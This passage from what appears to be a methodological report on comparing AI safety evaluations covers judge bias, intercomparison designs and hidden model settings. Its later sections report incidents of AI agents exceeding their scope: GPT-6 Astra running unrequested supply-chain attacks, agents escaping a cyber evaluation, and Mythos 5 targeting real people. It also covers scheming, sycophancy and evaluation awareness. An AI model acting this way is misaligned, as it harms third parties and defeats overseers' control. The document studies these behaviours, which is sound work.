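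Hossain and colleagues ran a small experiment closer to this design. They trained judges from three base models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The correlation across the whole group, which included two prompts for each model, fell slightly from 0.174 to 0.153. They trained on only about 200 pairs with one seed, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included. The result does not support preference optimization as the cause of shared errors across developers, but the experiment is too limited to rule it out.

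### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Researchers often treat agreement between models as evidence that a result is correct. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, took its reference labels from one model family. A model from another family then labeled all 322 test items without seeing those labels and agreed on 313, or 97.2%.

1. Each model is right more often than it is wrong.
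2. The models make their errors independently.
3. Independent models rarely make the same error on the same item.
4. The models gave the same answer.
5. The answer is therefore probably right.

The usual objection is to step 2. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The next table shows how the value of their agreement depends on how correlated their errors are.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance of being right when they agree |
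|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The second model raises confidence by 14 points if the errors are independent, 6 if they correlate at 0.5, and none if they are identical. Defenders of the argument can therefore reply that agreement still carries some information when errors are partly independent. Kohli's data support this reply. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been with independent errors, which would have made unanimous answers right more than 99.9% of the time.

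Despite the reply, step 1 may hold for most questions but fail for a particular kind, where agreement points toward the wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the 2 to 3% of problems on which every model in a panel agreed on a wrong answer. In the genuine cases, the models had made the same wrong assumption, such as a convention about how to report a chemical quantity.

Unanimous answers can be wrong much more often on an unfamiliar test. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models discussed a reasoning problem and a reworked version with the same structure. On the reworked version they agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers. An accuracy of 90.9% for unanimous answers on one test therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on another.

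If every item in *PolyRoute* has only one correct label, at least one of the two labels is wrong on each of the 9 disputed items. We can't tell from these disputes how many of the other 313 items were given the same wrong label twice.

### What can expose shared bias

To detect a shared bias, an evaluator needs a reference that does not share it, most commonly a set of human labels. Suppose people label 200 of a model's responses and find that the judge counted 16 refusals as compliance and missed 4 real cases of compliance. The judge's estimate of the compliance rate is then 6 points too high (12/200), with a standard error of 2.2 points. The evaluator should repeat this for each model, because the judge's bias may differ between them. In the twin study, human labels roughly halved the estimated failure rate, and comparisons between the models could not have revealed that error.

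*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) used a human-coded database of 300 writing systems in the same way. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek answered ten yes-or-no questions about each system, such as whether it is written from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. These shared errors were biased towards saying that a system had a feature, with 3.9 times as many false positives as false negatives.

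Human references can be wrong too. Of the 172 errors, 43.6% were about whether the writing system had a religious use. If the database defines religious use more narrowly than the models do, many of these are differences of definition rather than errors. Without this feature, the ratio falls from 3.9 to 1.8.

People may also share the models' bias, since models learn from human writing. Kohli estimated that ten human labels carried as much information as about 4 to 6 independent ones, which was more than the nine models provided. The human estimate is probably too high, because the reference answers came from the same group of annotators.

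Evaluators can avoid labeling natural responses by testing a model trained to have a known behavior. A developer could train a model to comply with requests about one topic and refuse all others, and confirm that it does so reliably. If 20% of the test requests are about that topic and the evaluation reports 26% compliance, the reported rate is 6 points too high for this model. The bias may not be the same for ordinary models, because deliberately trained behavior can be more obvious, and so easier for a judge to label, than behavior that arises by accident.

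Evaluators can also build a second test differently, for example by replacing multiple-choice questions with realistic tasks that software can check automatically. If the two tests are meant to measure the same thing but give clearly different rates, at least one is biased or they measure different things. If they give the same rate, the argument from agreement applies to the tests too. Its weakest step is still the assumption that they are independent, because two tests that use the same source of prompts or the same judge can share a bias, just as two models can.

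## Common protocols and tests repeated by several laboratories

When two laboratories test models independently, they usually choose different prompts, software and scoring rules, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree. In an intercomparison, several laboratories or modeling groups follow one protocol, which fixes everything except what they want to compare.

Climate scientists have developed common protocols furthest. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1989. Each group ran its own atmosphere model with the same historical sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so differences in the simulated ocean could not explain differences in the results. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) followed in 1995 for models that simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. Its sixth phase involved 33 modeling groups in 16 countries. Participating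 groups run the same benchmark simulations, including one in which atmospheric carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples.

### Three kinds of ensemble

An ensemble is a set of simulations that differ in a chosen way. Three kinds of ensemble that climate scientists use have counterparts for language models.

| What changes | What the spread measures | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions of one model | Internal variability | Repeated sampling from one set of weights |
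| Parameters of one model | Effects of settings | Branched training from one checkpoint |
| The whole model, under one protocol | Structural differences | A panel of models from several developers |

The climate is chaotic, so a tiny change in the starting temperatures or winds eventually produces different weather. The spread among runs of one model that differ only in their starting conditions is its internal variability. If researchers change a parameter instead, any difference beyond internal variability is an effect of that parameter. Models from different groups differ in their equations, software and grids, so researchers can use a multi-model ensemble to measure the combined effect of these structural differences but not the effect of each one.

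Researchers need restarts to interpret the other two kinds of ensemble. Suppose several models' average results have a standard deviation of 3 points, each average comes from five restarts, and restarts of the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points. Internal variability then contributes 2²/5 = 0.8 to the variance of 9, which leaves 8.2 for real differences between the models. With a single run of each model, the expected variance would be 8.2 + 4 = 12.2, about a third of it due to chance.

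An evaluator can repeat a test of one set of language model weights by sampling new responses, but repeating a test of a training recipe needs new training runs.

### AIMIP: an intercomparison that also constrains training

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of weather and climate from six groups. Most intercomparisons leave the construction of the models to each group, but this protocol required every group to train only on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The models then simulated 1979 to 2024, with the last ten years outside the training data. Each group submitted five simulations, and the organizers also requested simulations with the sea surface 2°C and 4°C warmer.

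Different training data can therefore explain little of the disagreement between these models, whereas it is almost always a possible explanation when language models disagree. Not every submission followed the protocol. For example, the DLESyM group submitted an existing model whose training data ran to mid-2016 and so included 1.5 years of the test period.

The models gave fairly similar predictions of how the atmosphere responds to El Niño, but different predictions for a warmer ocean. With the sea surface 4°C warmer, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM predicted extra warming over land, as physics-based models do. Three other models predicted cooling over land, which is implausible.

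Henn and colleagues considered whether this came from how the models handle sea surface temperatures over land, where the data have no values. Some groups filled the gaps with a constant, one interpolated from the ocean, and others merged the ocean data with separate values for land. The models' results do not group by method. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM-HRD both use merged data, but ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land and NeuralGCM-HRD warmed it. The method could still matter within one model, and retraining that model with a different method would test this directly.

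Henn and colleagues were more confident about why ACE2.1-ERA5 underestimated the historical warming trend, which a similar earlier version had captured. They think the cause is probably the protocol's ban on carbon dioxide as an input. The protocol banned it because a model could use its steady rise to infer the date and memorize when particular events happened. However, the new version also differed in its training period, normalization step and treatment of near-surface variables. Comparing the eight AIMIP models cannot settle the question because none received carbon dioxide as an input, but retraining ACE2.1-ERA5 with carbon dioxide and no other change could.

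The protocol also let each group choose how to produce its five simulations. The ACE2.1-ERA5 group changed the starting date, the ArchesWeatherGen group changed the random seed, and the cBottle-1.3 group combined different training checkpoints and two ways of sampling. cBottle-1.3 had a wider spread than most models, but its spread includes the effects of these settings, so it is not a fair measure of internal variability.

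### Where the comparison with climate models fails

All climate models simulate the same Earth, so if two of them disagree about the past, at least one is wrong, and comparing them with observations can often show which. Most of the AIMIP models underestimated the warming trends to some degree. Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this shared bias. The observational record has its own errors, particularly for rainfall, and it includes no period when the ocean was 4°C warmer.

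Two language models can disagree without either being wrong, because one may really comply with more harmful requests than the other. No historical record gives the correct rate for either. Climate models are also better documented. The AIMIP groups published their training and inference code, so outsiders can see that ACE2.1-ERA5 uses a different normalization step. In both fields, models with different names may share components or data, so the effective number of models can be much smaller than the number in the panel.

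When several laboratories test the same language model under the same conditions, there is one correct result, and they should all get it apart from noise. Any larger difference must come from how they ran or scored the model.

### The institutes' pilot in 2024

The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran a joint testing pilot on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, which used existing capability tests to study the testing method rather than the model.

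All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Singapore's first result was 89.9% and the US result was 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to the software that extracts the final answer and to limits on the length of the reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

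The 6.3-point correction combines the effects of both settings, which the institutes did not publish separately. The UK score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the US score. Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples, which may be why their final scores were closer. If Singapore and the United States had tested different models, the original 6.5-point gap would have looked like a difference between the models.

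On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The UK and Singapore prompts differ only in the examples, as far as the table shows, so the examples may account for the 4.2-point gap. Neither the UK nor the US prompt included examples, but the two differed in reasoning and instructions, so their 9.4-point gap combines the effects of those two settings. The gap between Singapore and the United States combines the effects of all three settings. Running the UK prompt with reasoning and the US prompt without it would separate the effect of reasoning from that of instructions.

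### Later joint exercises

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then turned to safety. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the third exercise, which tested AI agents. In one part, two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model behaved safely in about 33 to 57% of tasks and the smaller, open one in 14 to 35%.

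Singapore ran both models with the same scaffold, and the larger model did better in every language, so its advantage does not come from a difference in laboratory or scaffold. Differences between languages are harder to explain, because most languages had their own translators and annotators. For example, AI judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators but were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Either the judges treated Mandarin transcripts differently, or the Mandarin annotators were more lenient than the other annotators. Annotators who labeled transcripts in two languages could help separate these explanations.

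The other part tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) states that three members of the network ran these tests. They agreed on a baseline, including a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings, mostly one at a time. This design measures each setting's effect near the baseline, but not how the settings interact.

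Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the agent's instructions or removing individual tools. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues think this happened because the models had different sampling limits. The model that temperature did not affect could choose only from the 64 most probable tokens, with a further limit that cut off the least probable 5%, while the other model had no such limits. If they are right, temperature interacted with another inference setting rather than with the models' weights, and the interaction should disappear when both models have the same limits.

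The exercise also tested whether a token limit explained one model's failures on the harder benchmark. The model had used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate, so it had run out of tokens mostly because its search was unproductive. The institutes estimated the effect of smaller allowances without new runs, by counting how many successful attempts had finished within each limit.

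### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models as well as their own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its results the same day. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

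OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests on the same models, so the effect of the laboratory cannot be separated from the effects of the test, the scaffold and the judge. OpenAI ran the Claude models with reasoning in most tests, while Anthropic turned it off in its main automated audit. If the companies ranked o3 and Claude differently, any of these factors could be the reason.

Some comparisons made by a single company were more informative. OpenAI ran Claude with and without reasoning in several tests. Opus 4 performed worse with reasoning in tests of scheming, such as lying about a task or sabotaging it. The weights and tests were the same. OpenAI also read many transcripts from a jailbreak test in which o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models. It concluded that most of the gap came from its automated grader, which often counted a polite redirection as a failure.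 The grader made these errors for every model, but more often for Claude.

The tests may also have been unusually hard for their own developer's models. OpenAI developed many of its scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own models, and Anthropic designed its blackmail and document-leak scenarios around Claude's known problems. However, Anthropic's engineers had optimized its scaffold for Claude, which could have made the tests easier for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think these errors complicate the results on deception and self-preservation but do not substantially affect those on misuse and sycophancy.

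Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less resistant to harmful requests than o3. That agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the companies used different prompts, scaffolds and judges. The comparison between o3 and the Claude models is less settled, since o3 often did as well or better in Anthropic's main audit but had no such advantage when a second automated auditor tried to elicit harmful outputs. The second audit used a different auditor model, a different judge and shorter conversations, so the cause of the change is unclear.

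Neither company claimed to offer a precise comparison. Each company would have to run both sets of tests on all six models to separate the effect of the laboratory from the effect of the test.

### A design with 240 runs

Suppose three laboratories agree to test four models on one set of harmful requests. They use two temperatures, 0 and 1, and either call the model directly or use a scaffold. They run each combination five times, which gives

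$$4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 5 = 240 \text{ runs}$$

where a run is one pass through all the requests. Five repeats is a reasonable number, since Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, although a safety test could behave differently.

The next table shows which comparisons the laboratories could make and how precise each would be if repeated runs of the same combination had a standard deviation of 2 points.

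| Comparison | Runs in each group | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, all models | 120 | 0.26 |
| Two laboratories, all models | 80 | 0.32 |
| Two models | 60 | 0.37 |
| Two temperatures, one model | 30 | 0.52 |
| Two laboratories, one model | 20 | 0.63 |
| Interaction of temperature and scaffold, all models | 60 | 0.52 |
| Interaction of temperature and scaffold, one model | 15 | 1.03 |

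Each interaction row compares four groups of runs, and the other rows compare two. The errors measure only the variation between repeats, not how much the results would change with other requests.

Comparing laboratories separately for each model is especially useful because it can reveal when one laboratory's software misreads one model's answers. That model's score will be off only at that laboratory. The 2024 pilot could not have detected this problem because it tested only one model.

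The laboratories can also separate the effects of running the models from those of scoring without any new runs. If each laboratory scores all 240 sets of responses, a difference between two scores for the same responses must come from scoring. If the same software gives different scores to two laboratories' responses, the difference must come from running the models, or from noise. However, if all three laboratories use the same judge, its bias will appear in every result.

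### Dropping half the combinations

Temperature (0 or 1) and scaffold (with or without) give four combinations. If the laboratories keep only two, the same two for every model, they lose precision and cannot estimate the separate effects of both settings. They cannot measure the effect of temperature if both combinations use temperature 0, or the effect of the scaffold if both are direct calls. If they keep direct calls at temperature 0 and the scaffold at temperature 1, both settings change together, so their effects are confounded.

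A better plan gives different halves to different laboratories. It still takes 120 runs.

| Laboratory | Models 1 and 2 | Models 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Direct at 0, scaffold at 1 | Direct at 0, scaffold at 1 |
| Y | Scaffold at 0, direct at 1 | Scaffold at 0, direct at 1 |
| Z | Direct at 0, scaffold at 1 | Scaffold at 0, direct at 1 |

Suppose model 1 complies with 10% of requests in direct calls at temperature 0 and 29% with the scaffold at temperature 1, both at laboratory X. At laboratory Y, it complies with 19% with the scaffold at temperature 0 and 14% in direct calls at temperature 1. If *t* is the average effect of raising the temperature and *s* the average effect of adding the scaffold, then

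$$t + s = 29 - 10 = 19, \qquad t - s = 14 - 19 = -5$$

so *t* is 7 points and *s* is 12. A laboratory that scores every response 3 points too high does not affect this result, because each equation uses results from only one laboratory. The plan does assume that temperature and the scaffold have the same effects at both laboratories.

The interaction is harder to recover. The average rate is 19.5% at laboratory X and 16.5% at laboratory Y. That 3-point difference could mean that temperature and the scaffold interact by 6 points, or that laboratory X reports higher rates regardless of the settings. Laboratory Z can help distinguish these explanations because it runs models 1 and 2 under the same conditions as X, and models 3 and 4 under the same conditions as Y. Comparisons with Z therefore show how much of the difference comes from the laboratories themselves. This works only if each laboratory's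 error is the same for all four models, which would not be the case if a laboratory misread the answer format of some models but not others.

Cutting repeats is usually a safer way to save money. Running all 48 combinations twice takes 96 runs and still lets laboratories estimate every effect in the original design separately, but standard errors rise by about 58%.

Even the full design cannot show which training choices caused a gap between two models. To isolate one choice, the laboratories could train two branches from each of two checkpoints, one with extra safety data and one without. The same 240 runs would then measure the effect of that data for each checkpoint.

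## Settings that outsiders cannot see or change

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of OpenAI models on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on a target outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure came from a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

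Astra and Sol differ by 22.9 percentage points. If AISI ran both models equally often, it needed at least 48 runs per model to get both percentages, with 14 attacks by one model and 3 by the other. With 48 runs each, the gap would be about three standard errors. The true error may be larger because runs of the same scenario probably resemble one another, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

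AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which language models simulated the whole environment and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were off. AISI controlled most of the test conditions, but not how OpenAI had trained the models.

| Role in the comparison | Settings and information |
|---|---|
| Fixed by AISI | Simulated environment, task, automated replies, classifiers off |
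| Varied by AISI | Wording of the task's scope |
| Observed by AISI | Transcripts, including the model's reasoning |
| Controlled only by OpenAI | Pretraining data, rewards in reinforcement learning, training seeds |

The wording of the scope accounts for part of Astra's rate. When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, the attacks became much rarer, although Astra still completed some. Sol's rate could fall by at most 6.3 points, so if Astra's fell by more than that, the explicit wording must also have narrowed the gap between the models.

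The automated replies were the same for every model but could affect only Astra, because Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission before attacking. Astra often asked, and the reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI could measure the effect of this setting by replying "no" instead.

The two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test, which measures whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI built the test after the July incident in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face.

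Both results can be right, because the tests use different tasks and may define a violation differently. Astra may also have learned to avoid the kind of violation in OpenAI's test without learning the general rule. To check this, an evaluator would need to know which examples and rewards OpenAI added. OpenAI says only that its alignment improvements range from what the pretraining data contains to how responses are graded during reinforcement learning. In its system card, OpenAI discusses how the tests relate to training and acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the tests show.

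Capability is another possible explanation, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. In a separate analysis of attempted cheating, AISI found no correlation with capability across developers, and inferred from this that training techniques substantially shape the behavior. But even if capability is ruled out, any other difference between the models' training recipes and runs could be the cause.

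### Four groups of settings

Whether outsiders can attribute a disagreement to a setting depends on whether they know the setting's value and whether they can change it. A setting can be visible and adjustable, visible but fixed, hidden but inferable, or hidden and not inferable. The table sorts seven settings as they appear to an ordinary customer of a commercial model.

| Setting | Group | Example |
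|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | Visible and adjustable | Astra's levels of reasoning effort |
| Safety classifiers | Visible but fixed | Astra's cyber classifiers |
| System prompt | Hidden but inferable | OpenAI's change to ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025 |
| Routing | Hidden but inferable | The choice between a fast and a reasoning model when GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT |
| Silent updates | Hidden but inferable | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
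| Training data | Hidden, mostly not inferable | The new composition of Astra's pretraining data |
| Post-training | Hidden, mostly not inferable | The grading used in Astra's reinforcement learning |

Outsiders can infer some settings, but not with certainty. A customer may guess from a response's speed and style which model produced it, or get a model to repeat its system prompt, but the guess can be wrong and the repeated prompt incomplete. Researchers can also partly infer some training details by estimating a data mixture from generated text or recognizing a pretraining run from its failures. Neither method reveals the order of the data or the weight of each reward.

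Which group a setting falls into also depends on who is running the evaluation. Customers cannot change the cyber classifiers, but AISI could test Astra without them. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, so users of those apps can see them but not change them. The training data of an open model such as Olmo 3 is also visible, and anyone who can pay for another training run can change it.

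Even when evaluators can adjust a model's reasoning budget, they may disagree about the model because they set different limits. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power in tests of AI agents changes both the agents' measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

Some settings may change in response to the evaluation itself. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. An outsider who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account could plausibly trigger the flag, and would then measure a more cautious model than most customers get. Sending the requests in random order and checking whether refusals become more common over time would help detect this.

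The model version can also be uncertain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four models for sabotage of safety research. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so its results may not hold for the released version. Later versions bring further changes. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Comparing refusal rates with the earlier Astra therefore measures the combined effect of that adjustment and everything else that changed.

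### Better training or awareness of the test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

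Both explanations predict good behavior when the model recognizes a test, but only improved training predicts it when the model believes the situation is real. An evaluator can try to vary that belief without access to training. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall.

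Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. These experiments were themselves simulated, which is a weakness because a model that suspects it is being tested may treat the statement that the target is real as part of the test.

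Anthropic compared models by replaying the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Every replay has the same history, so the models' earlier actions cannot explain the gap. But the other models might rarely have reached that point on their own, so the replays do not show how often they would attack in a complete test. The replays also cannot show which difference in training produced the gap.

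### What can be said without the setting

An evaluator who cannot learn a setting's value can still work out how large its effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose models A and B, with rates of 12% and 30%, had different hidden system prompts. If those prompts moved each rate by at most *L* points, up or down, from what it would have been under a common prompt, then the gap under the common prompt satisfies

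$$18 - 2L \le \text{gap} \le 18 + 2L$$

The limit counts twice because one prompt may have lowered A's rate while the other raised B's. With a limit of 5 points, the gap is between 8 and 28 points, so B still complies more often. With a limit of 9 points, the gap is between 0 and 36 points, so B may not comply more often than A.

A classifier that only blocks harmful answers cannot raise the compliance rate, and knowing this narrows the range of possible gaps between the models. If each model had an unknown classifier that lowered its rate by at most 5 points, the rates without classifiers would be 12 to 17% for A and 30 to 35% for B, and the gap would be between 13 and 23 points.

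These ranges leave out sampling error. With 100 requests each, the 95% interval for the gap between A and B ran from about 7 to 29 points. Adding 10 points in each direction for the hidden prompts widens it to −3 to 39 points, so even the 5-point limit would leave the sign of the gap uncertain.

The limit has to come from experiments that vary the same kind of setting, preferably on the same models, and not from the two published rates. Results from other models can suggest a figure, but 5 points would often be too low, since thinking and quantization each changed some models' rates by more than that.

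A useful limit on the effect of training choices is even harder to justify, because supervised fine-tuning alone cut Olmo 3's unsafe answers by 36 points. To account for the whole gap between Astra and Sol, a hidden setting would need to have moved their rates in opposite directions by about 11.5 points each, which a difference in post-training could easily do.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

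A safety result can become outdated without notice if the developer changes the model behind an interface. An evaluator can check for changes by sending a fixed set of prompts several times each, saving the responses, and repeating this later. With an open model, the evaluator can compare a provider's responses with those from their own copy of the weights.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy. If *x* and *x′* are responses from the first set, *y* and *y′* are responses from the second, and *k* measures the similarity of two texts, then

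$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where *E* is an average. The result is zero if the distributions are the same, and grows as responses become more similar within each set than between the sets.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a fixed refusal and a fixed answer, and *k* is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. If the model refused 90% of the time in March and 70% in April, the formula gives 2 × (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.08. To see whether chance could produce this value, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the March and April labels among the responses to each prompt, recalculating the value after each shuffle. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.08 or more, the interface has probably changed.

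In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the responses of 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models with those of the weights Meta had released. The responses of 11 interfaces differed.

A positive result does not identify which setting changed, because a new system prompt, lower numerical precision and further fine-tuning can all alter the distribution. The change may also alter the wording of responses without affecting safety, as happened with Kaya's 8-bit models.

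A test can find no difference even when the model has changed. For example, if an update affects only one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 100 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Outsiders also have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can compare the interface's current responses with its past ones but not with those of the version in the developer's safety report.

### How OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy

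Developers can investigate a change much further than outsiders can. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behavior to several training changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data.

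One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI was less sure about memory, which increased sycophancy in some cases but was not shown to do so generally.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no sycophancy rates for versions with and without each change. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. With three changes, testing the old model, each change alone and all three together covers five of the eight possible versions. Those tests can show that the changes interact, but not which ones do. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy, so the separate tests may not have measured the relevant behavior.

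Outsiders who had saved earlier responses could confirm that the model had changed, but not why. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. Because the restoration undid every training change at once, the return of more balanced answers is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but equally consistent with a single change having caused the earlier shift.

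OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes planned fixes to both training techniques and system prompts, so outsiders could not separate the causes by comparing later versions either. Researchers could add a similar reward to an open model to test whether the mechanism is plausible, but this would not measure how much of the effect in GPT‑4o came from the reward.

### Why developers keep settings secret

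OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and training method. A detailed training recipe would help rivals copy an expensive model, and a precise description of a classifier could help attackers evade it. Developers may also fear lawsuits over copyrighted training data, and they can't publish users' private conversations.

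AI developers have recently become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Developers have stronger reasons to keep some settings secret than others. A competitor learns little from a version number, the date of an update or whether an interface uses a classifier, but an evaluator needs all three to interpret a change in results. Exact data mixtures and reward weights are more valuable to competitors and are also the hardest settings for outsiders to infer.

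### Ways to give outsiders more access

Inference settings and updates are the easiest things for developers to disclose. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. Outsiders can partly check such a promise by testing whether the model has changed. Training recipes are harder for developers to disclose and reveal less about causes, because the effects of the differences between two recipes still can't be separated.

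Separating the effects of hidden training settings requires training more models. An evaluator could ask OpenAI to take one checkpoint of Astra, finish its training with Sol's reinforcement learning rewards in one branch and Astra's in another, and supply both for AISI's test without saying which is which. OpenAI could keep the rewards private but would have to pay for the additional training, ideally with several seeds. Testing a change in pretraining data could require another pretraining run. The evaluator would also have to trust that the branches differ only as described. If the evaluator and OpenAI agreed in advance on the number of branches and the analysis, OpenAI could not report only the favorable results.

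Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could check the branches and training records themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept them. An episode from August 2026 illustrates the possible benefit. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity.

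In the Mythos 5 investigations that followed in October, AISI analyzed the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers could not do. AISI (2026) and Anthropic published independent analyses on the same day. But AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements, and its experiments varied the model's context rather than its training. An embedded evaluator could also request training experiments, but confidentiality rules might keep the evaluator from publishing the details others need to check the result. Giving more people access to the company's secrets would also create a security risk.

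Open training pipelines, like that of Olmo 3, let anyone repeat the analysis. Lu and colleagues could measure the effect of safety text because they had a public checkpoint and could control every later stage. But openness gives developers' recipes to their competitors. It may also harm the public, because users can fine-tune away the safety training, and a developer cannot withdraw weights once people have copied them. Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. The effect of Lu and colleagues' safety text seemed to depend on its share of pretraining, and outsiders do not know what share of Astra's pretraining was safety text.
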